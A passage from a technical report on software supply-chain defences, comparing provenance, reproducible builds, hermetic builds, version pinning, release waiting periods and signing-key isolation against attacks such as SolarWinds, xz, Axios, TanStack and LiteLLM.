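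The maintainers also say that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours, which seems optimistic. The outside researcher's report came only half an hour after the first packages appeared, and much of the later delay was in getting them removed. The alert would also have depended on the attacker carelessly breaking the tests, which TanStack counts as luck. If the tests had passed, the runs could have ended normally.

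Another option is to require a person to approve each release. According to TanStack's postmortem, trusted publishing has no such review, so any code in an authorized workflow can publish. npm has since added staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. A stolen OIDC token would then not be enough to release a package to users. But the maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong. A maintainer should be suspicious of a request that follows a failed run or covers 42 packages nobody meant to release, but might approve a planned release that contains a malicious dependency.

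### How many packages have provenance, and who checks it?

Most packages still have no provenance. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby), and found that 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation for their latest version, depending on the registry.

Provenance is much more common among active packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* sampled packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and found provenance on at least one release for 43% of those on npm and 40% on PyPI. The sample favours projects that release often, many of them automatically, and these are the most likely to have a suitable workflow. The two results are compatible because registries contain many packages that maintainers rarely update.

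Only 17.5% of the npm packages in the study's census of attacks had an earlier release with provenance or trusted publishing. For the rest, a malicious release without provenance would not have looked unusual.

npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to verify attestations with a separate command after downloading a package, but there seems to be no public count of how many do. The best available figure is for an optional pnpm setting that refuses a package version if its evidence is weaker than an earlier version's. The study found 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that had turned it on. Private repositories would add to this number, but it is tiny compared with the millions of projects that use npm packages.

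The setting is also a much simpler check than the one SLSA describes. It compares the kind of evidence each version has but doesn't check whether the package came from the right repository. A consumer can also raise an alert whenever the signing identity changes, but in the study this produced alerts for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signed releases, mainly because the certificates include the branch or tag name. That name often changes between releases for harmless reasons, so a usable rule has to ignore it.

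Even the simple check sometimes blocks legitimate software. In the study's tests, pnpm refused to install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages at their latest version. Fourteen of those failures came from version 6.3.1 of the semver package, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older series. Exceptions for it appeared in 994 repositories. Comparing a release only with others in the same series would have avoided this problem, but would also have let through the malicious Axios 0.30.4, which npm attributed to the same account as the genuine 0.30.3.

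The setting flagged 17 malicious releases in the study's reconstruction of past attacks that used stolen credentials. According to the study, the attackers could have got 15 of them past the check by adding evidence with the access they already had. The TanStack attacker didn't need to add any because the project's own release job had supplied it.

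## What can reproducible builds detect?

A provenance record is only as trustworthy as the platform that signed it. Reproducible builds let other people check that platform's output. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same source, tools and instructions always gives bit-for-bit identical output. To check a program, two or more independent parties build the same version and compare the hashes of the results. If the hashes differ, something changed during at least one of the builds, and somebody has to find out what. If they match, either nobody tampered with the builds or the same tampering affected all of them.

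A rebuilder is a person or organization that repeats other people's builds to check the results. An attacker who controls the original build system can stay hidden only by controlling the rebuilders as well. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work in open-source software, describes an experimental setup for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The setup consults two independent rebuilders before installing a package, and blocks the installation if the package or any of its dependencies is unconfirmed.

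### Why honest builds differ

Suppose two engineers build version 2.4 of the desktop chat app from the earlier example, using the same source and tools. The build writes the current time into the app and packs the files in whatever order the computer's file system lists them, so the hashes differ even though nobody has tampered with anything. The hashes in the table are invented.

| | One engineer | The other engineer | Both, after the fix |
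|---|---|---|---|
| Build time written into the app | 1 December, 10:00 | 2 December, 15:30 | 30 November, 09:00 |
| Order of files in the package | menu.js, chat.js | chat.js, menu.js | chat.js, menu.js |
| Hash of the package | 3e1a… | b07c… | 52d9… |

The developer fixes the time by making the build use the date of the last source code change instead of the computer's clock, and fixes the file order by sorting the files by name before packing them.

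Builds of real programs vary in many other ways. For example, a build may record the folder it ran in or the compiler version. Reproducible Builds maintains a tool called diffoscope that finds where two outputs differ. It also maintains disorderfs, which deliberately makes the file system behave unpredictably so that developers discover during testing whether a build depends on file order.

### SolarWinds: clean source, compromised build server

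SolarWinds sells Orion, which organizations use to monitor their networks. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate the 2020 attack, describes malware on a server that built Orion. When the server started compiling Orion, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original after the compiler finished. The malware also checked that the replacement was compatible with the existing source, because a failed build might have made developers investigate. SolarWinds then signed the backdoored build and sent it to customers as an ordinary update (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021).

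Developers who reviewed the stored source would have found nothing wrong. A second build on a clean machine would have compiled the original file and given a different result. But SolarWinds would have had to make Orion's builds reproducible beforehand. Otherwise, the backdoor would have been one of many differences, the rest of them harmless. The second machine would also have had to be out of the attackers' reach, since the same malware on both machines could have produced matching backdoored versions.

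Some of the 2026 attacks left a similar mismatch. The malicious LiteLLM versions in March contained code that was not in the project's main branch, and TanStack's release job picked up malicious code from a contaminated cache. A clean rebuild from either project's source would have produced packages that differed from the published ones. But PyPI blocked the LiteLLM versions quickly, so a rebuild would have protected users only if they had waited for its result before installing, as in the Debian experiment.

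### xz: a source archive that was already malicious

In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund looked into a half-second slowdown in remote logins and found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years gaining the project's trust and adding the backdoor piece by piece.

Open-source projects usually keep their source in a version control system such as Git, and many also publish each version as a compressed release archive. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains that Jia Tan hid malicious code in test files in the Git repository, where it did nothing. The instructions that activated it during a build were only in the release archives, which many Linux distributions used to build xz.

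Any number of honest rebuilders could have started from the same archive, produced the same backdoored program and reported matching hashes. A successful rebuild shows that the program corresponds to the source the rebuilders used, but not that the source is safe.

Malka argues that comparing the archive with the Git repository doesn't work well in practice, because legitimate archives often differ from Git too. Maintainers add generated files, such as manuals and configuration scripts, so that users need fewer tools to build the program. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, calls checking such differences by hand "hard and boring work". Josefsson considers having distributions stop using archives that differ from Git, or having someone write a recipe for producing each archive from Git so that outsiders can verify it. The database project PostgreSQL has made its archives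 reproducible in this second way, but Malka expects adoption to be slow because each project's maintainers must do the work.

Malka's own proposal doesn't depend on the maintainers. A distribution would build the program once from the release archive and once from Git, then compare the finished programs. If the extra files in the archive are harmless, the results should be identical.

Malka tried this on NixOS, a Linux distribution. The two results matched for a recent version of xz. They also matched for the backdoored version, because Jia Tan had designed the backdoor to activate only on certain systems, such as Debian and Fedora. When Malka changed the build so that the backdoor would activate, the comparison exposed it, and the affected library grew from 210 KB to 258 KB. The method might therefore have caught the attack if Debian or Fedora had used it, but would have missed it if only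 NixOS had.

Comparing the two builds would also have failed to reveal the backdoor if Jia Tan had put the activating instructions in Git, since both builds would then have contained it. But the instructions would have been easier for other developers to notice there, which is presumably why Jia Tan kept them out.

Debian has begun to check its source archives more systematically with Debaudit, which it describes as a service that compares its source packages with the original projects' releases or Git repositories. In January 2026, a contributor to a Debian mailing list wrote that about 8% of the source archives in Debian's development version could not be proven identical to the original releases, and that this "severely undermines reproducible builds". But comparing archives with the original release would not have revealed the xz backdoor, because the project's own maintainer had published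 the altered archive.

### When the compiler is malicious

Rebuilders also have to trust their compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Ken Thompson explained the danger in a 1984 lecture. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so developers use each version to build the next. Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor when it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the code that does both.

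The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. Everyone who uses the compiler will get backdoored programs from clean source, and all their hashes will match. Thompson built a working version but never released it, according to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation sets out a test for this attack, diverse double-compiling, which developed an idea from Henry Spencer. For a compiler that was built from its own source, the test works as follows:

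1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a different, trusted compiler. The result won't be identical to the suspect compiler, because different compilers produce different machine code, but it should do the same job.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden malicious code, it and the new compiler from step 1 implement the same source code, so they should produce identical output. If it does contain malicious code, the result of step 2 will lack that code and the comparison will fail. The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input.

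The trusted compiler might be malicious too, but Wheeler replies that the attacker would have to subvert both compilers in a way that affects this test, and that the defender can choose the trusted compiler after the attack has happened. A match shows that reviewers can judge the compiler by reading its source, which is much easier than inspecting machine code, but it does not prove that the compiler is harmless.

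Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, later tried it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared so much software.

Another approach, bootstrapping, avoids relying on an existing compiler. Developers start with a program small enough for a person to inspect in full. They use it to build a simple assembler (a tool for producing machine code), then a better one, and eventually a modern compiler. Malka notes that the Guix project starts from a program of only 357 bytes. Neither approach protects against malicious hardware.

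AI developers are more likely to encounter a counterfeit tool than a compiler like Thompson's. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the altered copy had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. A rebuilder with a genuine copy of Xcode would have produced a different app.

### Current reproducibility rates

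Reproducibility rates vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things.

| Software | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, on ordinary 64-bit PCs | Built 37,469 packages in varied conditions | 95.2% reproducible |
| Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS | Rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots | 69% identical in 2017, 91% in 2023 |
| F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps | Rebuilt 18,904 app versions that had matched when published | 83% could still be rebuilt, and 94% of those were identical |
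| PyPI, with Google's OSS Rebuild | Tried to rebuild 10,449 releases | 56.5% rebuilt, and 19.1% of those were identical |
| PyPI, with Oracle's Macaron | Tried to rebuild the same releases | 68.0% rebuilt, and 15.4% of those were identical |

The Debian figure comes from a test site run by Reproducible Builds. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team calls this site a stress test in a message to Debian developers. A separate service tries to recreate the exact packages that Debian distributes, using a record of how Debian built them. Reproducible Builds says that only the second kind of test can reveal a compromised build system.

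Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages that the service can't reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from its next release (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Maintainers can request exceptions.

Even a 95.2% reproducibility rate would cause trouble for a user who required every dependency to be reproducible. If a program needed 50 packages and each had an independent 95.2% chance of being reproducible, the chance that all of them were would be 0.952⁵⁰, or about 9%. In practice the chances are not independent, and common packages get more attention. In June, for example, a Debian developer noticed that every package in one of Debian's basic container images had become reproducible.

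The Nixpkgs figures come from *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025). About 99.8% of the packages could be rebuilt, whether or not the result matched the original, because Nix precisely records each package's dependencies and build steps. Of the packages that didn't match, 15% contained the build date. A later report by the same researchers gives a reproducibility rate of up to 93% for 2024.

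A package that was once reproducible may not stay that way. Arch Linux also rebuilds its official packages, and its rebuilder reported the search tool grep as reproducible, but a user who tried later got a different result. The build downloaded translations from the internet, and these had presumably changed. Old versions of Android apps have a similar problem. In the F-Droid study, missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds.

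### Why Python packages rarely match

Packages on PyPI are much harder to reproduce because their publishers use many different build tools and often don't record how they used them. A rebuilder has to work out which repository, commit and instructions produced each package.

Google's *OSS Rebuild* automatically rebuilds the most popular packages on PyPI, npm and crates.io. When a rebuild succeeds, Google publishes its own SLSA provenance for the package, so users don't have to rely entirely on the publisher's account. The tool removes differences caused by things like archive compression before comparing the files, so they don't have to be identical (Google, quoted in Willison's *Introducing OSS Rebuild*).

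*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2026) tested OSS Rebuild and Macaron on popular PyPI packages. The tools often couldn't identify a package's source or recreate the environment it needed. Computing power is not the main obstacle, since all the attempts together took about 24 days on a single Mac, or less than two minutes each on average.

Sometimes a tool chose the wrong source. For the freezegun package, Macaron followed the publisher's provenance to the commit that started the release job. The job then updated the version number in a later commit, so Macaron built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. Its developers have since fixed the problem, but the case shows that accurate provenance can still lead a rebuilder to the wrong code. Version tags can also point to the wrong code because they can be moved.

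If a company treated every mismatch as a possible attack, more than 80% of the successful rebuilds would raise an alarm or have nothing to be compared with. Engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Dietrich and colleagues therefore wrote a program that disregards differences they judged harmless, such as the version of the packaging tool, and records each rule it applies. Among rebuilds with confirmed matching source, it accepted 78.9% from OSS Rebuild and 60.2% from Macaron.

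This makes rebuilding far more useful, but the better of these results covers only 4,374 releases, about 42% of the 10,449 the researchers tried. The researchers also reviewed the program's rules by hand, and a mistake in them could cause the program to overlook a malicious change.

### AI frameworks and GPU software

These PyPI results don't cover the software closest to model weights. Dietrich and colleagues excluded 1,731 releases with compiled components because neither tool can rebuild them. PyTorch and vLLM both include compiled code, much of it for GPUs. No public study seems to have measured how often such GPU software can be reproduced.

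There are reasons to expect lower rates. Compiled packages depend on exact versions of the compiler and other tools, and NVIDIA distributes many of its GPU libraries only in compiled form, so outsiders have no source to rebuild. Fixes can also take a long time to be applied. In May 2026, a Debian developer updated several packages, including GPU software for AMD and Intel chips, with patches that had been waiting for more than a year.

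Both tools failed to rebuild LiteLLM, even though the study classed it as pure Python. OSS Rebuild could not handle the build tool for version 1.83.13, and Macaron could not get the exact build tool that a test release of version 1.84.0 required. Both versions came after the March attack. A user could not have used either tool to check independently whether a new LiteLLM release matched its source.

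### Rebuilding an AI developer's own software

Outsiders can't rebuild a closed-source app such as ChatGPT's desktop version, so the developer has to run the second build itself or pay another organization to do it. A second build job in the same GitHub organization would add little protection against an attacker with the owner's powers, like the one behind LiteLLM's second compromise, in October. Using another hosting provider, with separate accounts and different administrators, would be safer. DevGuard, a security project, builds its container images on both GitHub's platform and separately hosted GitLab servers, then compares the hashes.

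An outside rebuilder is more independent, but giving it the source code creates another place the code could leak from. Kettle, a build system that Reproducible Builds described in May, could reduce this risk by using confidential computing to hide the source from the machine's operator. The hardware also signs a record of the inputs and output. The developer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

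Reproducible builds are harder to do and check on Apple's platforms. Wheeler's page cites the messaging company Telegram, which found that macOS lacks the kind of containers that Linux developers use to give every build the same environment. Apple also encrypts iOS apps in its store, which makes them hard for outsiders to compare. An AI developer could avoid the encryption by comparing its builds before sending them to Apple.

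Apps should also be compared before they are signed. Reproducible Builds describes a similar problem with signing Linux kernel modules (add-ons to the core of the operating system). If each build creates a new signing key, the results differ. If every build uses the same key, outside rebuilders can't take part without it. Comparing unsigned apps avoids differences caused by signing, and rebuilders don't need the key.

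A rebuild won't detect a malicious dependency if both builds install it, as they will if the developer has locked the malicious version. If the developer hasn't locked versions, the second build may download a clean one, but the mismatch will look like an ordinary update. Rebuilding can't verify the model itself either, since large training runs seldom produce the same weights twice.

Google argues that with separate rebuilds, a publisher's CI environment "no longer needs to be load-bearing" for a package's security. This is reasonable for tampering, but not for theft. Even if the malware in OpenAI's signing job had copied the certificate, a rebuild of the app would still have matched. A thief would gain much less from the rebuilding machine, though, because it doesn't need signing keys, publishing tokens or access to production systems.

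## How much do hermetic builds, pinned versions and waiting periods prevent?

Rebuilding an app and comparing the two builds doesn't expose a malicious package that both install. Three other controls can keep such packages out or limit what they do. A hermetic build can use only inputs declared in advance and has no other network access. Pinning specifies each dependency by exact version or hash, so it can't change unnoticed. A waiting period makes the package manager refuse versions published too recently, which gives other people time to find malware in them.

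Suppose the example chat app uses Axios. Pinning keeps the app on one version until an engineer changes it, and a waiting period limits which versions the engineer can choose. A hermetic build uses the pinned version and only declared inputs, and Axios can't access the network during the build.

### How hermetic builds work

The early draft of SLSA required hermetic builds at Level 4. A project had to declare every source, build step and dependency, including transitive ones, with references that could not later point to something else. The build platform downloaded and checked these inputs itself, then ran the build steps with the network cut off, so package code never ran with network access.

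Bazel, a build tool from Google, divides a build into steps, each with a list of the files it needs. It normally runs each step in a sandbox, a separate working folder that holds only the listed files, so a step that looks there for anything else fails. Developers can attach a hash to each download, and Bazel rejects a file that doesn't match. By default, though, the steps can use the network and read some other files on the machine, so a developer who wants a strictly hermetic build has to change the settings.

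Nix, the package manager behind NixOS, is stricter. On Linux, it builds each package in a sandbox without network access unless the user turns the sandbox off. Steps that download files can use the network, but the developer must specify the hash of the result beforehand, and Nix rejects any result that doesn't match.

SLSA 1.0 dropped Level 4 and its requirement for hermetic builds. The draft's definitions were explicitly subject to change, particularly those for the top two levels.

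### A malicious package in a hermetic build

Suppose an engineer updated the chat app's dependencies in the early hours of 31 March, and the lockfile then named Axios 1.14.1 with its correct hash. A hermetic build is designed to accept declared inputs, so it would download that version, confirm the hash and put the malicious package into the app.

However, the attack would probably have stalled in a build without network access. Datadog Security Labs found that the malicious dependency added to Axios downloaded its remote access trojan when it was installed. Offline, it could not have fetched the trojan or sent a signing certificate to anyone. TanStack's attacker also needed the network to obtain an OIDC token and upload packages to npm. Blocking network access can protect the build even if nobody recognizes the package as malicious.

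How well a hermetic build works depends on how firmly the developer cuts off its network access. The SLSA draft asked only for "best effort" and said that the block "need not stop a determined adversary", so a container was enough. The draft's main purpose was to make the provenance list every dependency, so the block only had to stop honest teams from downloading undeclared files. A lab that wants to prevent theft needs a stronger barrier, such as a firewall outside the machine that runs the build.

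Secrets can also leak through build logs. In 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a popular GitHub action, and CI/CD secrets then appeared in the logs of many affected repositories (*The Custody Envelope Threshold*, 2026). Cutting off the network inside the build would not have prevented this leak, because the CI/CD system collects the logs itself.

Malicious code can also leave the build inside the finished app, which will run on users' computers with their internet connections. Some release steps can't be hermetic at all. For example, a developer has to contact Apple to get an app notarized.

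### Pinning and lockfiles

A lockfile protects a build only if the package manager installs the versions it lists. `npm install` may rewrite the lockfile if it no longer matches the direct dependencies in `package.json`. `npm ci`, which is meant for CI/CD systems, stops with an error instead. The lockfile also records a hash for each package, so the installation fails if a registry supplies a different file under the same version number.

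Pinning the Trivy scanner to a version from before the attack would have kept the malicious version out of LiteLLM's build in March. But pinning a version doesn't show whether it is safe, and developers have to change pins to get new features and security fixes. Many leave this to tools such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily. Other automated tools accepted about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. A project that pins everything can therefore still adopt a malicious version within a day, without anyone having read the change.

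GitHub's guidance describes pinning an action to a full commit hash as the only way to use it as an unchangeable release, and organizations can require this by policy. Workflows pinned to hashes of earlier commits would have been safe from the tags that attackers moved in the tj-actions and Trivy cases.

Few projects pin their GitHub Actions by hash. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows and found that 6.3% pinned at least one action by hash, while 93.7% used at least one tag. Among the Python projects, which are closest to most AI software, only 2.7% of workflows pinned an action by hash. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites another study in which fewer than 3% of repositories followed recommendations such as using commit hashes. These figures may be out of date, since the attacks of 2026 gave developers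 a strong reason to pin.

A pinned action can still fetch unpinned packages, container images or other actions when it runs. If a workflow pinned a scanner's action by hash but configured it to install the latest scanner, an attacker could compromise the workflow by publishing a malicious release of the scanner.

### Internal mirrors

An internal mirror is a company's own package server, which stands between its machines and the public registries. When a build requests a package, the mirror supplies a stored copy or, if the company's rules allow it, fetches one from the registry. The company points its package managers at the mirror and blocks direct connections to npm and PyPI.

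The mirror can then apply a waiting period to everyone at once. SafeDep's *PMG dependency cooldown* describes a similar filter on a developer's own machine. It removes recent versions from the information npm sends, so the package manager normally chooses an older version that still fits the project's requirements. A public registry can do the same. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the Ruby package server gem.coop offers an address where new packages appear only after 48 hours, and users only have to change the address.

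A mirror might have helped OpenAI in May, when two employees' devices had not yet received the company's new package manager settings. If those devices had been able to reach npm only through a mirror, the settings on each device would have mattered much less.

Mirrors also store copies of packages, so a build can still get an old package after the registry deletes it. But a mirror may keep supplying a malicious version after the registry has removed it, unless someone deletes the mirror's copy too.

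### Limits on install scripts

The TanStack malware ran through npm's install scripts, according to InfoQ (2026), so the block that npm introduced in July would have stopped both it and the Axios malware.

Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the LiteLLM attacks or Mistral's malicious Python package, because their code ran after installation, when Python started or a program imported the package. Developers also have to make exceptions for packages that need their install scripts. If an exception covers later versions of a package, an attacker who takes over that package can publish a version with a malicious install script, and it will run.

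### Which attacks would a waiting period have stopped?

The table compares one-day and seven-day waiting periods against four malicious releases and shows whether blocking install scripts would have stopped the malware.

| Malicious release | Time exposed | One-day wait | Seven-day wait | Blocking install scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios 1.14.1 | 2 hours 54 minutes, until removal | Excluded | Excluded | Effective |
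| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | About 1 hour 43 minutes, until PyPI stopped offering it | Excluded | Excluded | Not effective |
| TanStack packages | About 20 minutes, until detection | Excluded | Excluded | Effective |
| xz 5.6.0 | 34 days, until disclosure | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not effective |

The Axios times come from the maintainer's timeline, which Solar Designer quotes, and the LiteLLM times come from Jensen and Wang. For TanStack, the postmortem reproduced by traeai gives the time until an outside researcher noticed the attack. Removing the packages from npm took longer, but the warning came almost a day before a one-day wait would have ended.

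The xz figure runs from 24 February 2024, the release date of version 5.6.0 given in *(Urgent!) Potential Backdoor in a Compression Package Used in Linux Distributions*, a warning on a Kenyan mailing list. It ends on 29 March, when Freund (2024) told other developers in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. A second backdoored version, 5.6.1, came out on 9 March and was public for 20 days. A three-week wait would still have let in version 5.6.0.

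In these four cases, a seven-day wait does no better than a one-day wait. The longer period helps with malware that takes several days to find. William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a three-day wait is enough to avoid most of them.

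These reviews probably overstate the benefit because they include only attacks that somebody discovered. They leave out, for example, a malicious package that has gone unnoticed for a year. Attacks that are discovered quickly are also more likely to become well-known examples.

A waiting period also protects only the downloads it is applied to. The LiteLLM row covers the Python package, but *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that several general tags for LiteLLM's container image, including "latest", also led to malicious copies. A server that fetched the "latest" image that day would have received the malware whatever its Python settings. Pinning the image by hash would have prevented this.

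Waiting periods can also fail when attackers move existing tags. *Dependency cooldowns*, an article that recommends waiting, calls the Trivy attack "a different animal" because the attackers redirected references that projects already trusted. A tool that checks only the age of new versions may miss such a change. According to *package managers need to cool down*, Dependabot measures the age of a GitHub Actions release from the date of the commit behind its tag, so a release published yesterday from a 100-day-old commit passes a seven-day wait.

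### Defaults and adoption

Waiting periods began as a way to avoid broken builds. The update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019, partly because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Package managers added waiting periods for security much later, with pnpm and Yarn doing so in September 2025 and Bun in October. The Python installer uv, which already accepted fixed cutoff dates, added rolling periods in December. pip followed in early 2026, at first with fixed dates only, and npm in February.

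Most of these settings do nothing until a developer turns them on, but some tools now wait by default:

| Tool | Default wait |
|---|---|
| pnpm, since version 11.0 | One day |
| Dependabot | Three days |
| Renovate's recommended configuration, for npm packages | Three days |
| VS Code, for automatic extension updates | Two hours |

The pnpm figure is from mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. Classmethod, a Japanese technology company, dates Dependabot's change to July 2026. VS Code's two-hour delay would be too short for an attack that lasted as long as the one on Axios. It also doesn't apply to first-time installs or to extensions from trusted publishers, such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

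Waiting-period settings are easy to get wrong. A value of 7 means seven days in npm, seven minutes in pnpm and seven seconds in Bun. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had no delay because it had misspelled the name of Dependabot's setting.

Of the 1,462 popular GitHub repositories in the study, all of which used Dependabot, 135 (9.2%) had adopted its waiting period by the end of April 2026, ten months after the feature became generally available. None of the 135 had abandoned it completely, which suggests that the delay causes little trouble for those who choose it. Adoption grew fastest in March and April, around the time of the Axios attack, though the study does not establish that the attack was the reason.

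Most projects that set a general delay chose seven days, and many may have followed a tool's suggestion. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker, and one checker, zizmor, flags any wait shorter than seven days. The study ended before Dependabot introduced its three-day default, so far more projects should be waiting now. The study didn't test whether the projects that waited suffered fewer attacks.

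### Late security fixes

Waiting periods delay security fixes. An attacker who learns of a flaw from its fix can exploit that flaw against everyone who has not yet updated.

Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from its waiting period and turns off the equivalent pnpm and Yarn settings when it proposes such an update. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay if the version in use has a known vulnerability. These exemptions work only if someone has published a security advisory. If maintainers fix a flaw quietly and announce it later, the tool delays the fix like any other update.

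A waiting period of a few days adds little to the delays most projects already have. *Beyond the YAML File* cites research showing that most workflows use actions at least seven months out of date. The flaw that exposed OpenAI's user forum in June had been fixed about a year earlier, so a seven-day wait would have made almost no difference. The same wait could matter much more for a lab that normally installs fixes within hours.

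### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to act as unpaid testers by installing malware first. The attack ends only because one of those testers notices that they were hacked. If everyone waited, malware might go undetected until the waiting period ended.

If everyone waits before installing new releases, the wait protects them only to the extent that scanners and researchers can find malicious packages without relying on victims' reports. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity found the TanStack attack, and automated scanners can check a new release whether or not anyone has installed it. But the March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because the malware crashed the machines of people who had installed it. If they had waited a week, the discovery might have come a week later.

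The essay proposes that registries hold every new release in a queue before anyone can download it. Scanners could examine the release during the wait, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who might spot a release they had not made. Debian already holds packages for two to ten days before moving them from its development version to its testing version. A queue would also protect developers who install a package outside a project, where the project's settings don't apply.

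Without staff to review urgent releases, a queue would delay security fixes for everyone. The essay suggests charging companies for faster reviews. It notes that the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, recently received $1.5 million from Anthropic, partly for supply-chain security.

### Patient attackers

GitHub acknowledges that a waiting period does little against a backdoor that stays dormant or a maintainer who sabotages their own project. Waiting can stop some attacks through a compromised build system, though GitHub is too pessimistic about these and lists them as a third exception. Attackers used TanStack's own release system, and LiteLLM's in October, but people noticed the packages so quickly that even a one-day wait would have excluded both sets.

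Patient attackers are a more serious problem. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) observes that weeks or months can pass between an attacker's first steps and the malicious release, whereas the release usually survives for only hours or days. insanitybit argues that developers should instead fix the underlying weaknesses, which are stolen credentials and package managers with too many privileges. Solutions to these, such as sandboxing, have existed for decades.

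A sandbox works on the first day and doesn't need anyone else to find the malware. But it is harder to set up than a waiting period, which takes one line in a configuration file, and many build tools are designed to use the network.

A sandboxed build would not have stopped the xz attack either, which took years to prepare. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) explains that the backdoor waited on other people's servers for hidden commands from the attacker. It didn't need to steal anything from the machine that built it, so a hermetic build with every version pinned would have delivered it intact.

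## How can signing keys and deployment credentials be kept out of a build's reach?

Waiting periods, pinning and hermetic builds all let some malicious packages through. A developer can limit what those packages gain by never running a dependency's code where it can read or use a valuable secret. Restricting use matters too, because malware that can't copy a signing key may still be able to get a file signed with it.

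### Codecov and HashiCorp's signing key

Codecov sells a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. In 2021, many customers ran a Codecov script, the Bash Uploader, in their CI/CD jobs to send in the results. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)*, an attacker found a key to the company's cloud storage in a container image that Codecov had published. These images consist of layers, and a secret can remain in an early layer even if a later one deletes it.

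With that key, the attacker replaced the script that customers downloaded. The new version copied the job's environment variables, including any passwords and keys. The US cybersecurity agency CISA dates the first change to 31 January in *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021). Nobody noticed until 1 April, when a customer found that the script's hash differed from the one on GitHub. SLSA lists Codecov among the attacks that provenance could have exposed, although the customer detected it with only a hash comparison.

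One affected customer was HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud systems. A few of its pipelines ran the script, and HashiCorp (2021) found that their environment variables included its private key for signing releases. HashiCorp used this key to sign the lists of hashes that users check their downloads against. A thief could have signed a list for a malicious version of Terraform, but would still have needed a way to get people to download it.

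Codecov told its customers about the breach on 15 April. By 22 April, 81 days after the attacker first changed the script, HashiCorp had replaced and revoked the key and re-signed most of its existing releases. Terraform checks the signatures on its add-ons automatically, so on 26 April HashiCorp also published versions of Terraform that accepted the new key. It compared its releases with known good copies and found no evidence of tampering.

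HashiCorp signed its macOS and Windows programs and its Linux packages separately, and the exposed key did not affect those signatures. The test coverage tool never needed the release key and could read it only because both were in the same job.

### Splitting the release job

Suppose the developer of the example chat app has one job that installs the npm packages, builds the app, tests it and signs it. The developer could split the work into three jobs, each on a fresh machine:

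1. The build job installs the packages and produces an unsigned app. It has no signing key, publishing token or cloud credentials.
2. The test job gets a copy of the app, installs the testing tools and reports the results. It can't replace the original.
3. The signing job gets the original app and the test results, signs the app and sends it to Apple for notarization. It installs no npm packages and never runs the app.

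The table shows what a malicious package used in the build could do under this arrangement and two simpler ones. In remote signing, the key stays on another machine, which signs files on request.

| Arrangement | Copy the signing key | Get other files signed | Put malicious code in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job, key on the runner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One job, remote signing | No | Yes, while it can use the job's access | Yes |
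| Three separate jobs | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row because the build job has to run the package to make the app. Splitting the release protects the key, but the developer still needs other defences to keep malicious code out of the app. A malicious testing tool does less harm after the split because it can no longer change the app that users receive.

These results depend on keeping the jobs separate. A shared cache, as at TanStack, or a persistent self-hosted runner can let malware move from one job to another. The build job also needs a token that can't edit the repository, or malware could rewrite the instructions for the signing job. The signing job has its own dependencies, such as the signing program and any ready-made actions, so the developer should keep these few and pin them.

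### Keys that no one can copy

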